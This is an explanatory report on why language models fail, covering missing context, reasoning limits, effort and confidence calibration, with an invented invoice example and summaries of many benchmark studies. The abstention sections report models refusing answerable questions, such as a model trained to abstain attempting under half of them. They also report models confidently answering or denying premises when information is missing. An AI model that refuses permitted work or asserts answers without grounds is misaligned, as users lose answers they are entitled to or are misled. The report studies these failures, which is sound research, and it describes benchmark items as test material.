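# Diagnosing language model failures: missing information, limited reasoning, lack of effort and miscalibrated confidence

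## What it means to diagnose a failure

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do "agents", programs that search files, write code and operate other software for a user. All of them make mistakes. Diagnosing a mistake means finding out why it happened, which a test score can't show because it gives only the share of wrong answers.

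The cause of a failure matters because different causes need different remedies. Someone who blames a model's reasoning may pay for a larger model when the actual problem was that nobody attached a file. When a model gets something wrong, many of the explanations people propose fall into four groups: the model lacked a fact, could not do the reasoning, put in too little effort, or weighed its evidence wrongly and so was too confident or not confident enough. Each is a hypothesis that may be wrong for a particular failure.

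### How a model arrives at an answer

Hallie (2026) explains how a language model generates text in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, written for users of Anthropic's programming agent. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token is added to the end of the text and the computation runs again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes.

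The model's weights turn the text into probabilities. They are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, and they hold the model's stored knowledge, which is everything it has from training. Its context is everything it can read when it answers: the prompt, attached documents, earlier turns and search results. If a software library came out after training ended, the weights contain nothing about it. A user can paste the library's manual into the context, and the model can work from it, but only for that request.

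The software usually picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. This makes a lot of informal diagnosis unreliable. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong in 30% of its runs. A user who sees the error, adds "please be careful" and tries again will get a correct sum 70% of the time even if the phrase does nothing. Testing whether a change helps requires comparing the failure rate over many runs with it and many runs without it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, Mitchell complains that studies of AI performance almost always report accuracy alone and never check how often a system gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated.

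Many current models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. Customers can see the number of reasoning tokens but not the raw text. They can also cap the total number of tokens in the reasoning and the answer, which gives the model a reasoning budget. A low cap can end a response before any of the answer appears, and an experimenter who overlooks this will mistake the cut-off for a reasoning failure.

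OpenAI's effort setting runs from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and guides how much the model reasons. Hallie explains that in Claude Code, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how much of a long task it does before returning to the user. The setting imposes no hard limit. The model receives the chosen level along with the prompt, and it learned in training how to behave at each level.

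### Four candidate causes and a test for each

An intervention test changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and looks at whether the failure goes away.

The test for missing information is to supply the fact. If the model fails without it and succeeds with it, the missing fact was at least part of the cause. This doesn't show whether the model had never stored the fact or had stored it but failed to produce it.

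To test whether limited reasoning caused a failure, the experimenter gives the model a larger reasoning budget or a tool such as a calculator. If the model then succeeds, the limit came from the conditions it was run under. If it still fails with the necessary information, a sufficient budget and the best elicitation (the prompting, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance) anyone has tried, the failure counts as a capacity limit. Because this diagnosis rests on ruling out other explanations, a better prompt could later overturn it.

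A test for lack of effort changes only the request, the incentive or the setting. If the model then does better on the same task, it was disengaged before. "Disengaged" here does not imply that the model has feelings, and it leaves open whether a model can be said to try.

To test confidence, the experimenter asks the model for a probability along with each answer. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% are right 80% of the time. The experimenter can also add new evidence and measure how far the probability moves, which shows how firmly the model held the belief. Unlike the other tests, asking for a probability measures something without removing a possible cause of the failure. Miscalibrated confidence seldom makes an answer wrong, but it leaves the reader without a warning that the answer may be wrong.

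The four categories in this report are one way to divide language model failures. No standard classification exists, and researchers group failures in quite different ways. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) separates failures in which the model commits to a wrong path early from those in which uncertainty builds up throughout. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) classifies an accounting agent's overconfidence as a communication error and includes a last label for failures that fit nowhere else.

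People who use these systems daily rely on a rougher diagnosis. Hallie advises checking the context first, including whether the prompt was vague and whether the model had the right tools. If the context was fine, the user should ask whether the model didn't know enough or didn't try hard enough. A skipped file or an unrun test suggests using a higher effort level, while an error that persists despite full context and a clear attempt suggests using a larger model. She offers this as a heuristic for choosing where to start, and it seems sensible for that purpose. However, it doesn't distinguish stored knowledge from reasoning ability, since a larger model is the remedy for both, and it doesn't treat confidence separately.

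### A wrong total

An invented case illustrates the tests. A supplier sent a small firm six invoices in March, numbered 1041 to 1046, for a total of 8,415 euros. The firm gives a model a folder of the invoices and asks how much the firm owes, but number 1044, for 1,400 euros, is missing. The five invoices in the folder total 7,015 euros, and the model answers 6,915.

That is 1,500 short: 1,400 for the missing invoice and 100 for a slip in carrying. Say, to keep the case simple, that the model makes the same slip on every run unless it has a calculator. The first two tests then give these totals:

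| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Five invoices in the folder | 6,915 | 7,015 |
| All six invoices in the folder | 8,315 | 8,415 |

Only the last figure is right. Supplying only the invoice or only the calculator still produces a wrong total, so investigators who test each change separately and score the results as right or wrong will mistakenly rule out both causes. Finding both requires testing all four combinations. Here the size of the error would also reveal them, because the two shortfalls simply add up, but many tasks offer no such partial credit. For example, a program with two fatal bugs crashes until someone fixes both.

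In another version of the test, the model again has no calculator, the folder and the budget stay the same, and the request adds only that the total will go to the firm's auditor. Adding "Check that the invoice numbers run without a gap" would supply a method as well as a reason for care, so the test would no longer change just one thing. This version also doesn't assume that the slip is inevitable. If the model then writes three times as much as before, adds the column twice and arrives at 7,015, it had by definition been disengaged, because it did better on the same task when only the request changed.

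But a larger reasoning budget might have led to the same second addition. The two tests share a confound because "more reasoning" and "more effort" both lengthen the trace, and the longer trace may have produced the result in either case. Anthropic's effort setting makes this worse because changing it also changes how much the model reasons. Anthropic recommends the setting for controlling how deeply Claude thinks when the model itself adapts the amount. *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, pairs each effort level with a default amount of thinking. At "low" the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at "max" it always thinks, with no constraint on depth.

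Three methods can help separate these causes, but only partly. One is to check whether the model reached its token limit. If it stopped after 300 tokens with 10,000 allowed, the limit did not cause the failure. Another is to give the model a calculator, which handles the arithmetic without a prompt to be more careful. An experimenter can also compare two requests at equal trace length, though traces of equal length may contain very different work.

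Lack of effort can also cause information to be missing. Suppose invoice 1044 was in a mail folder that the model could have searched. The invoice was then missing from the context because the model searched too little. Putting the invoice in the context would fix that part of the error, and so might the remark about the auditor, if it led the model to search the mail. If the model had no way to access the invoice, more effort would not have recovered the 1,400 euros. The model could at most have reported the gap in the numbering.

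The remaining possible failure is miscalibrated confidence. When asked, the model says its first total is 95% likely to be right. That one answer shows little, because calibration is measured over many answers. If the model gives a hundred totals at 95% confidence and only sixty are right, it is overconfident. In a single case, it is more informative to see how the model responds to new evidence. The supplier's own statement, with a balance of 8,415, should eliminate its confidence in 6,915, while a colleague's vague memory of "about seven thousand" should barely change it. If the model's confidence changes sharply in both cases, or in neither, it is weighing the evidence incorrectly. Better calibration would not have helped the model find the missing invoice, but the model would have warned that its total might be wrong.

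### Competence and performance

These tests rest on a distinction that Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s, in the study of human language, between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply it to machines, mainly with image classifiers in mind. A native speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows that the past tense is "swam". Babies drop their toys, but they also seem to know something about gravity, because they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. Poor motor control can explain the dropping.

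Sometimes removing the obstacle confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might have been because of their vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone concludes that we can more safely say a competence is absent once a fair test has failed to reveal it. The same reasoning supports a finding that a language model has a capacity limit, and that finding is also provisional.

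Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the obstacles matter. Their term is "task demands": challenges that come with a test and have nothing to do with the ability in question. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, whereas wrapping the same numbers in a story changes its task demands. For grammar, the demanding version of the test showed a model two sentences, one with "that chair" and one with "that chairs", and asked it to reply 1 or 2 for the more correct one. In the undemanding version the researchers asked nothing and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Another comparison set free answers against a choice between fixed options, on puzzles such as this: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so what does the coat cost? (The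 tempting answer is $3. The right one is $1.50.)

Thirteen open models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, generally did better on the undemanding versions, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. In one model that Hu and Frank followed through ten stages of training, the ability appeared earlier on the undemanding versions. In the Pythia family, however, the gap between free answers and fixed choices stayed roughly flat with size. Hu and Frank concede that their notion of a demand is informal.

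The price puzzles give another reason for caution. The small models there slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they much preferred odd answers that were neither. The ability they appear to have in a two-way choice might equally be an artefact of having only two options. These models were also small by the standards of 2026 and lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the size of the gaps won't carry over to current assistants. But for those assistants too, failing a test in one format is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

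### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) take the argument further in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They avoid the word "knowledge", which is open to the objection that it applies only to people, and define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair when nothing incidental interferes with the mechanism that performs the task. They observe that researchers who study people treat success as evidence of an ability and failure as evidence that it is absent. With language models, they say, researchers make only the inference from failure.

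One error they describe is overlooking incidental obstacles, which they call auxiliary oversight. There are at least three kinds of obstacle, including task demands and a shortage of computation. They compare a model short of computation to a student who fails at mental arithmetic but succeeds with pen and paper, and a reasoning trace serves as the model's paper. They illustrate this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything down. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few internal rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is a single illustrative example, but it isolates the effect of computation, which the invoice tests could not do, because the amount of computation changed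 while the request and the number of words stayed the same.

The remaining kind of failure is interference inside the model. Small networks that learn a certain form of addition can develop a general method for it and still get test items wrong, because answers memorised earlier in training compete with the method. None of the four intervention tests is designed to detect this. It would look like a capacity limit from outside, and only examining the network's internal workings could tell the two apart. A critic might reply that an ability so easily disrupted is merely fragile. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the competent mechanism and show that it works. The critic has a point for users who only need correct answers, but the two descriptions suggest different repairs.

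Researchers sometimes disagree about a failure only because they disagree about what is incidental to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat people at analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which language models do badly without a tool and which is not part of analogy. Both sides could accept the same scores, and an intervention test cannot settle their disagreement, because someone has to define the ability before choosing what to hold fixed. In the invoice case, giving the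 model a calculator is fair when testing whether it can reconcile accounts, but not when testing whether it can add.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the opposite error, which is to assume that a model has no real competence if it reaches the right answer by a nonhuman route. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if its method differs from the one taught in schools. Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that human thought is the natural standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. They reply that human thought is a good place to start looking, but that its features shouldn't be treated as requirements for competence.

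We should judge a model's strange method by whether it generalises, and on that the evidence can go against the models. Mitchell and her colleagues gave three reasoning models puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models worked from text and produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules fitted the examples in an unexpected way, and it would be chauvinism to dismiss those for being unexpected. Others did not fit the examples at all and gave the right grid by luck. When the same models worked from images, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions.

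## Information missing from the prompt or the documents

If an answer is not in the context, does not follow from it and is not in the model's weights, the model can get it right only by luck. For example, it cannot work out a figure from an invoice it was never given, however long it reasons. It can still point out what is missing, ask for it or look for it. Missing information is the easiest of the four causes to test for, because the test is also the remedy, which is to supply the information and see whether the error disappears.

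Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the relevant passage, or the model may have had the passage and misused it, and the user sees the same wrong answer in both cases.

### Sufficient context

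*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell these cases apart. By its definition, a question has sufficient context if the supplied text supports some plausible answer to it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it before anyone knows that answer.

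The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, label whether the text given with each question was sufficient to answer it. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, Gemini got 93% right. A cruder rule, which only checks whether the correct answer appears in the text, got 81%. The researchers then put the questions to several models and compared the proportions of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions when the text was sufficient and when it was insufficient. If the text was sufficient and true, missing text can't explain a wrong answer.

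The larger models of the time (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did well when the text contained enough information to answer the question, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. When the text was insufficient, they abstained more often and also gave more wrong answers. Insufficient text was common even in standard tests. In one test set, whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with text that didn't contain enough information to answer them.

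Those models are now two years old, and the results are more dated than the method. The two groups contain different questions, and the ones with insufficient text may also be harder in other ways, so missing text may not explain the whole gap. The label also has only two values, so passages that narrow down an answer without settling it are grouped with passages that don't help at all. *CLADE* (2026) studies these partially helpful passages.

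A false passage also counts as sufficient if it supports an answer. When a model faithfully repeats a wrong document, its error is therefore grouped with those that look like the model's own. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on the same questions with the evidence missing and with text that supported a wrong answer. The models abstained far less with the misleading text than with the evidence missing, in all 30 combinations of model, question set and abstention policy.

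### When a document defines its own words

An experimenter can avoid comparing different questions by asking the same question with and without the missing text. Wu and Xiao (2026) did this in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, using terms that a document defines itself. One contract in their collection defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in its Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under that definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. A model that sees only the reporting clause has no indication of this.

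They used four-option multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on such definitions. Some questions used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and others came from real contracts. Two further sets, from Reddit glossaries and the documentation of a decentralised exchange, were exploratory. They also tested whether the models could apply an unfamiliar definition at all, using 1,244 older questions that state a new meaning for a word. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 99.8%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time.

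On the 761 questions with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 70% right without the definitions and 97% with them. The definitions fixed 209 of its 229 errors and turned 6 right answers into wrong ones. To test whether any extra text about a word would help just by drawing attention to it, Wu and Xiao also had the model explain each term from its own general knowledge and then answer with that explanation in the prompt. This fixed 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones, so accuracy reached only 71%, which shows that the improvement came from the information in the source. On a subset of 456 questions, GPT-6 Astra's error rate fell from 18.2% to 1.8% when it had a short explanation drafted from the source.

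Results were more mixed on real contracts. In a sample of 1,500 contract questions that overrepresented hard ones, supplying the definition fixed 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but created 83 new ones. One definition referred to an exhibit redacted from the contract, so adding the definition still left some information missing. Other questions may have been faulty, or the model may have misapplied the definition. Wu and Xiao couldn't tell how much each of these problems contributed.

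DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated its wrong answers. When it answered the invented-vocabulary questions ten more times, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of the 229 it had first got wrong. A majority vote still left 142 of the 229 wrong. The model got 44% of questions wrong when they gave ordinary words a new meaning, compared with 25% for invented words, which at least look unfamiliar, and 15% for words used in their usual sense.

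In Wu and Xiao's tests of DeepSeek V4 Flash, low stated confidence and disagreement among ten samples gave little warning of wrong answers to a user who couldn't see that a definition was missing. They measured each signal by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Disagreement and low stated confidence both scored about 0.62. On ordinary words with new meanings, they scored 0.56 and 0.46 respectively, which is close to useless.

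Models drafted most of the questions and the answer key. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, mostly ones that checking models had disagreed about, and found 14 invalid or badly supported by the source. Removing those left the count of stable errors at 93 of 229, but most of the key remains unchecked. The multiple-choice format is another limitation, because the models being tested could not abstain, ask or search, and might have done so if given the option.

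### Abstaining when there is no answer

Tests of abstention let the model decline to answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reruns SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with short passages that sometimes don't contain the answer. A Claude model wrongly answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, and a Gemini model 11.3%. Three open-weight models without extra training for the task answered between 29% and 51% of them. The commercial models did better, but SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018 and they may well have seen it in training.

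Small models can do much worse. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports tests of 12 of them, the largest with 32 billion parameters, which were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the text was insufficient, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered.

A model might also know an answer that the documents lack. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tried to prevent this by asking about things too recent for the models to have learned. They collected pages from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025, then generated 300 questions from pages that appeared afterwards and 700 questions that the earlier pages answer. To check whether the models already knew the answers to the 300 questions, they asked them without any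 documents and compared the replies with the later pages.

One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the earlier pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no documents, made up the number 8. Qwen3 32B replied that the item doesn't exist in the game and so would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call a reply like Qwen's a premise denial and count it as a failure, because old information can't show what the game contains now.

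They tested 27 models under three conditions, running some of them both with and without a reasoning trace. These are the averages:

| | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches at the model's request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, went from abstaining on every question to abstaining on 18.6%. Some of that drop was desirable, because the percentages cover all questions, including those that the text made answerable. Thakur and colleagues looked only at questions that remained unanswerable and found that one search helped a lot.

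Further searching undid part of the gain and hardly improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't show whether the extra text or the prompt that invited more searching caused the loss. Larger open-weight models were more accurate, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention. With so few models, the test could have missed a modest effect.

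Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues did not try telling the models that the game may contain newer items. Adding a sentence to say so might be a simpler remedy and prevent many of the premise denials, so their figures may understate what these models can do.

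### Whether reasoning helps

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that think for longer notice less often that something is missing. The researchers assembled 20 sets of questions, some with false premises, some with no known answer and some that lack a necessary detail, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when its weight isn't given. For mathematics and science, they took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

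Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. The decline extended to mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. A larger reasoning budget made one of them more accurate on answerable problems but left its abstention the same or worse. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later results are mostly similar. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. Without documents, reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 models and raised it in none. With documents, the effect differed by model. In *UtilityBench* (2026), turning reasoning on in four models improved their accuracy on answerable questions but made them worse at refusing questions they should refuse. *The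 Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests models on robot instructions about objects in an image. Six leading models abstained on 41.3% of the instructions that named an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that could have meant more than one object. Models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less at higher reasoning levels.

So reasoning models are generally better at answering but worse at abstaining, though how much worse depends partly on the scoring. In the *Minecraft* test, many of the lost abstentions became premise denials, in which the model says that something doesn't exist. The finding about reasoning changes if these denials count as abstentions. It seems right not to count them when the user needs to know that information is missing, because the model had no grounds for the denial.

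It is less clear whether the models fail to notice the gap or notice it and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning traces that contained doubts but ended in a definite answer. This is weak evidence that the models noticed the gap, because when the researchers counted doubts in the trace as abstentions, they also counted more abstentions on answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to express the distinction. One suspected cause is training that rewards correct answers but not "I don't know".

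### Information lost in a memory system

Sometimes the user supplied the information weeks earlier, but the system has since lost it. Agents that work over long periods often rely on a memory system, software that condenses old conversations, stores the result and retrieves pieces of it later. The model receives only the retrieved pieces of those conversations.

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, tried to locate where information was lost. For each fact needed to answer a question, a judging model checked whether any trace of it was in the store, whether its important details had survived, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the answering model used it properly. The judge assigned the error to the earliest check that failed. It identified the right type of error 98.4% of the time on 100 examples that the researchers graded by hand.

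In one test conversation, a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories included the facts that he builds them and keeps a motivation chart, but omitted the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full new build but might tinker. The model never had the threshold, though its answer could be mistaken for vague reasoning.

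Garg and colleagues compared four memory systems. Mem0 often failed to store details from long biographies. The other systems rarely had that problem, but they dropped important conditions when condensing text, or failed to retrieve every relevant fact when a question needed several. The answering model rarely made errors, but it sometimes confused one person with another when the system retrieved too many biographies. Using a stronger model inside the memory system generally didn't help. Storing every conversation word for word prevented losses from condensing, but made scattered facts harder to find.

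The order of the checks makes some comparisons between systems misleading. A system that loses many facts at storage has fewer left to lose at retrieval, so a low count of retrieval errors doesn't mean it retrieves well. Ordinary document search can lose just as much. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, the relevant definition appeared in only 29% to 44% of the sets of passages the search returned. Software bugs can also remove information from the context. In spring 2026, one removed Claude Code's earlier reasoning.

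### Right answers without the text, and questions nobody asked

Models can answer correctly even when the text is insufficient. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered between 35% and 62% of such questions, often because they had learned the answer in training. But some correct answers remained after the researchers excluded every question that a model could answer without any text. A model has a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly, and a passage can supply the one fact that the model didn't learn in training. In other cases, the labeller had made a mistake.

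A model may also decline to answer a question that it can answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of a set of questions correctly with no documents. When the model received three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. It could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without documents, but replied "Not enough information" when the search missed the relevant passage. Supplying that passage would presumably have fixed the failure, but dropping the instruction might have fixed it too. To show that the model lacked the information, an experimenter should therefore also ask the question without the documents or the instruction. This test can still miss facts that are stored in the weights but that the model fails to produce.

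A model that lacks a fact and answers anyway makes a second mistake if it could have told that the fact was missing. The five invoices in the folder were numbered from 1041 to 1046, with 1044 missing, so a careful reader could have asked about it. Nothing in the trademark clause indicated that a definition was missing, so it would be unfair to blame a model for not asking about it. Supplying the missing text can't reveal this second mistake, because the model then has nothing to ask about. The experimenter has to leave the text out, make sure that a clue remains, and count how often the model asks. They also need to run the complete version, since a model that asks for more information every time would otherwise get a perfect score.

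## Facts the model has stored but does not recall

A model can get a factual question wrong even when it has stored the fact. For example, it may fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. The fact was in its weights, so the wrong answer was a recall failure. The difference matters to developers because supplying a missing fact takes more training data or a larger model, while a recall failure may need only a different prompt, a reasoning trace or further training in using stored facts.

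### Testing storage and recall separately

The Oasis question comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Developers very likely train on Wikipedia, so the researchers could test whether a model had stored a fact by recreating the context in which the fact would have appeared in training. They gave the model the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a question. A fact counted as stored if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts at either task. The models had to answer without a reasoning trace, because reasoning might have let them work out the answer from other facts.

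The recall test used four questions without the passage. Two were direct, asking for whatever the article mentions second, and two were reversed, asking for what it mentions first. Each pair used two different wordings. To pass, the model had to be right in more than half of its attempts at every one of the four. Running this test with and without reasoning sorts the facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Stored | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with reasoning |
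|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures became more common as the models grew, peaking at 33% with reasoning.

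Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show storage, but all four questions to show recall. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. Calderon and colleagues chose this scoring deliberately, reasoning that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, but that a model that knows a fact should be able to produce it however the question is asked. That definition is reasonable, but it means that the 26% to 34% includes facts that a model can recall in one direction. The scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts on the direct questions alone.

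The storage test may also count facts the model has not stored, because a hundred words of an article narrow down the possible answers and a strong model might guess the right one. The researchers reduced this problem by using a model to screen out guessable facts. Another check would be to use articles about events after a model's training ended, since any correct completions would have to be guesses or inferences.

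### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were most common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning. Earlier researchers had usually taken errors on rare facts as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store them.

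These results suggest that the leading models store most of these facts, at least among those prominent enough for Wikipedia. But the test treats each fact as either stored or not, although facts can be stored more or less firmly. If a model produces an obscure fact only when given the hundred words that precede it in the original article, "stored but hard to recall" and "weakly stored" may describe the same thing. In that case, including the fact more often in training might still be a good remedy.

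Reversed questions were harder too. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?", which researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. When the questions came with four answers to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

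Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to produce the answer in one of them. Another explanation is that once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned. The multiple-choice result is good evidence that the fact is stored, but it doesn't show that the model has a link from the club to the band.

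### Why a 2023 study blamed missing knowledge

An earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (Zheng, Huang and Chang, 2023), found few recall failures. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test set whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model got 70 wrong, and the researchers attributed 46 of those to factual errors. For these 46, they asked about the necessary facts in separate questions, then repeated the original question in the same conversation. They counted a recall failure if the model got both the facts and the repeated question right. This happened in 6 of the 46 cases (13%), and they attributed the rest to facts that the model had never memorised.

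The gap between that 13% and the figure of more than 70% for GPT-5.2 is probably only partly due to a real change in the causes of factual errors. GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model, and the Gemma results show that, on the same test, errors shift from storage to recall as models grow.

But the two studies would classify some errors differently even if they tested the same model. Zheng and colleagues define a fact as memorised if some suitable prompt brings it out, and they used a plain question as the prompt. Calderon and colleagues use plain questions to test recall, and they test storage with the surrounding article. Suppose GPT-3.5 could complete a sentence in the article on the Augusta Canal with the canal's length, but gave the wrong length when asked directly. Zheng and colleagues would count the fact as never memorised, while Calderon and colleagues would record a recall failure. One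 study also used questions that combine facts, while the other used single facts. And the 26% to 34% that Calderon and colleagues reported in 2026 is a share of all the facts tested, so it can't be compared with a share of errors.

Even the six recall failures are uncertain. One question was about Chang Ucchin, described as born in Korea "during a time that ended with the conclusion of what?" GPT-3.5 first replied that it needed more information. When the researchers asked for his birth year, it gave 1891. They then repeated the original question, and it gave the expected answer, the Second World War, which ended Japanese rule. But Japan annexed Korea in 1910, so if that answer is right, he wasn't born in 1891. The extra question helped without producing the correct birth date, perhaps by making a badly worded question clearer.

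### Labels based on repeated answers

A simpler method, which needs no source text, is to ask the model the same question many times and infer from the proportion of right answers whether it knows the fact. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Know More, Know Clearer* to decide what to train a model on next. They collect 16 answers to each question and label the knowledge "mastered" if about 80% or more are right, "missing" if about 20% or fewer are right, and "confused" in between. The cut-offs are flexible by 10 percentage points. A language model assigns the final label based on the pattern of answers and the tested model's uncertainty about them.

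The first assumption behind these thresholds is that the model lacks any fact it seldom produces. The method has no separate test of storage, so it would label many of Calderon and colleagues' recall failures "missing". A fact would get that label even if the model answered correctly three times out of 16, because 19% is below the cut-off. But a model that gives the correct release date of an album three times has almost certainly stored something about it.

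The thresholds also rely on the answer being hard to guess. On yes/no questions, a model that only guesses will usually look confused. Sixteen answers is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 75% on a question will get at least 13 of 16 right, which passes the 80% mark, about 40% of the time.

One of the researchers' own examples shows how hard the labels are to apply. Their instructions say that missing knowledge shows up as scattered guesses or high uncertainty, and their example is the release date of the Linkin Park album *One More Light*, 19 May 2017. But the original model and two retrained versions of it all gave the date as 17 June 2016. This repeated error looks more like a false fact the model has learned than a gap in its knowledge, and the remedy may be different because the correct date has to displace the wrong one.

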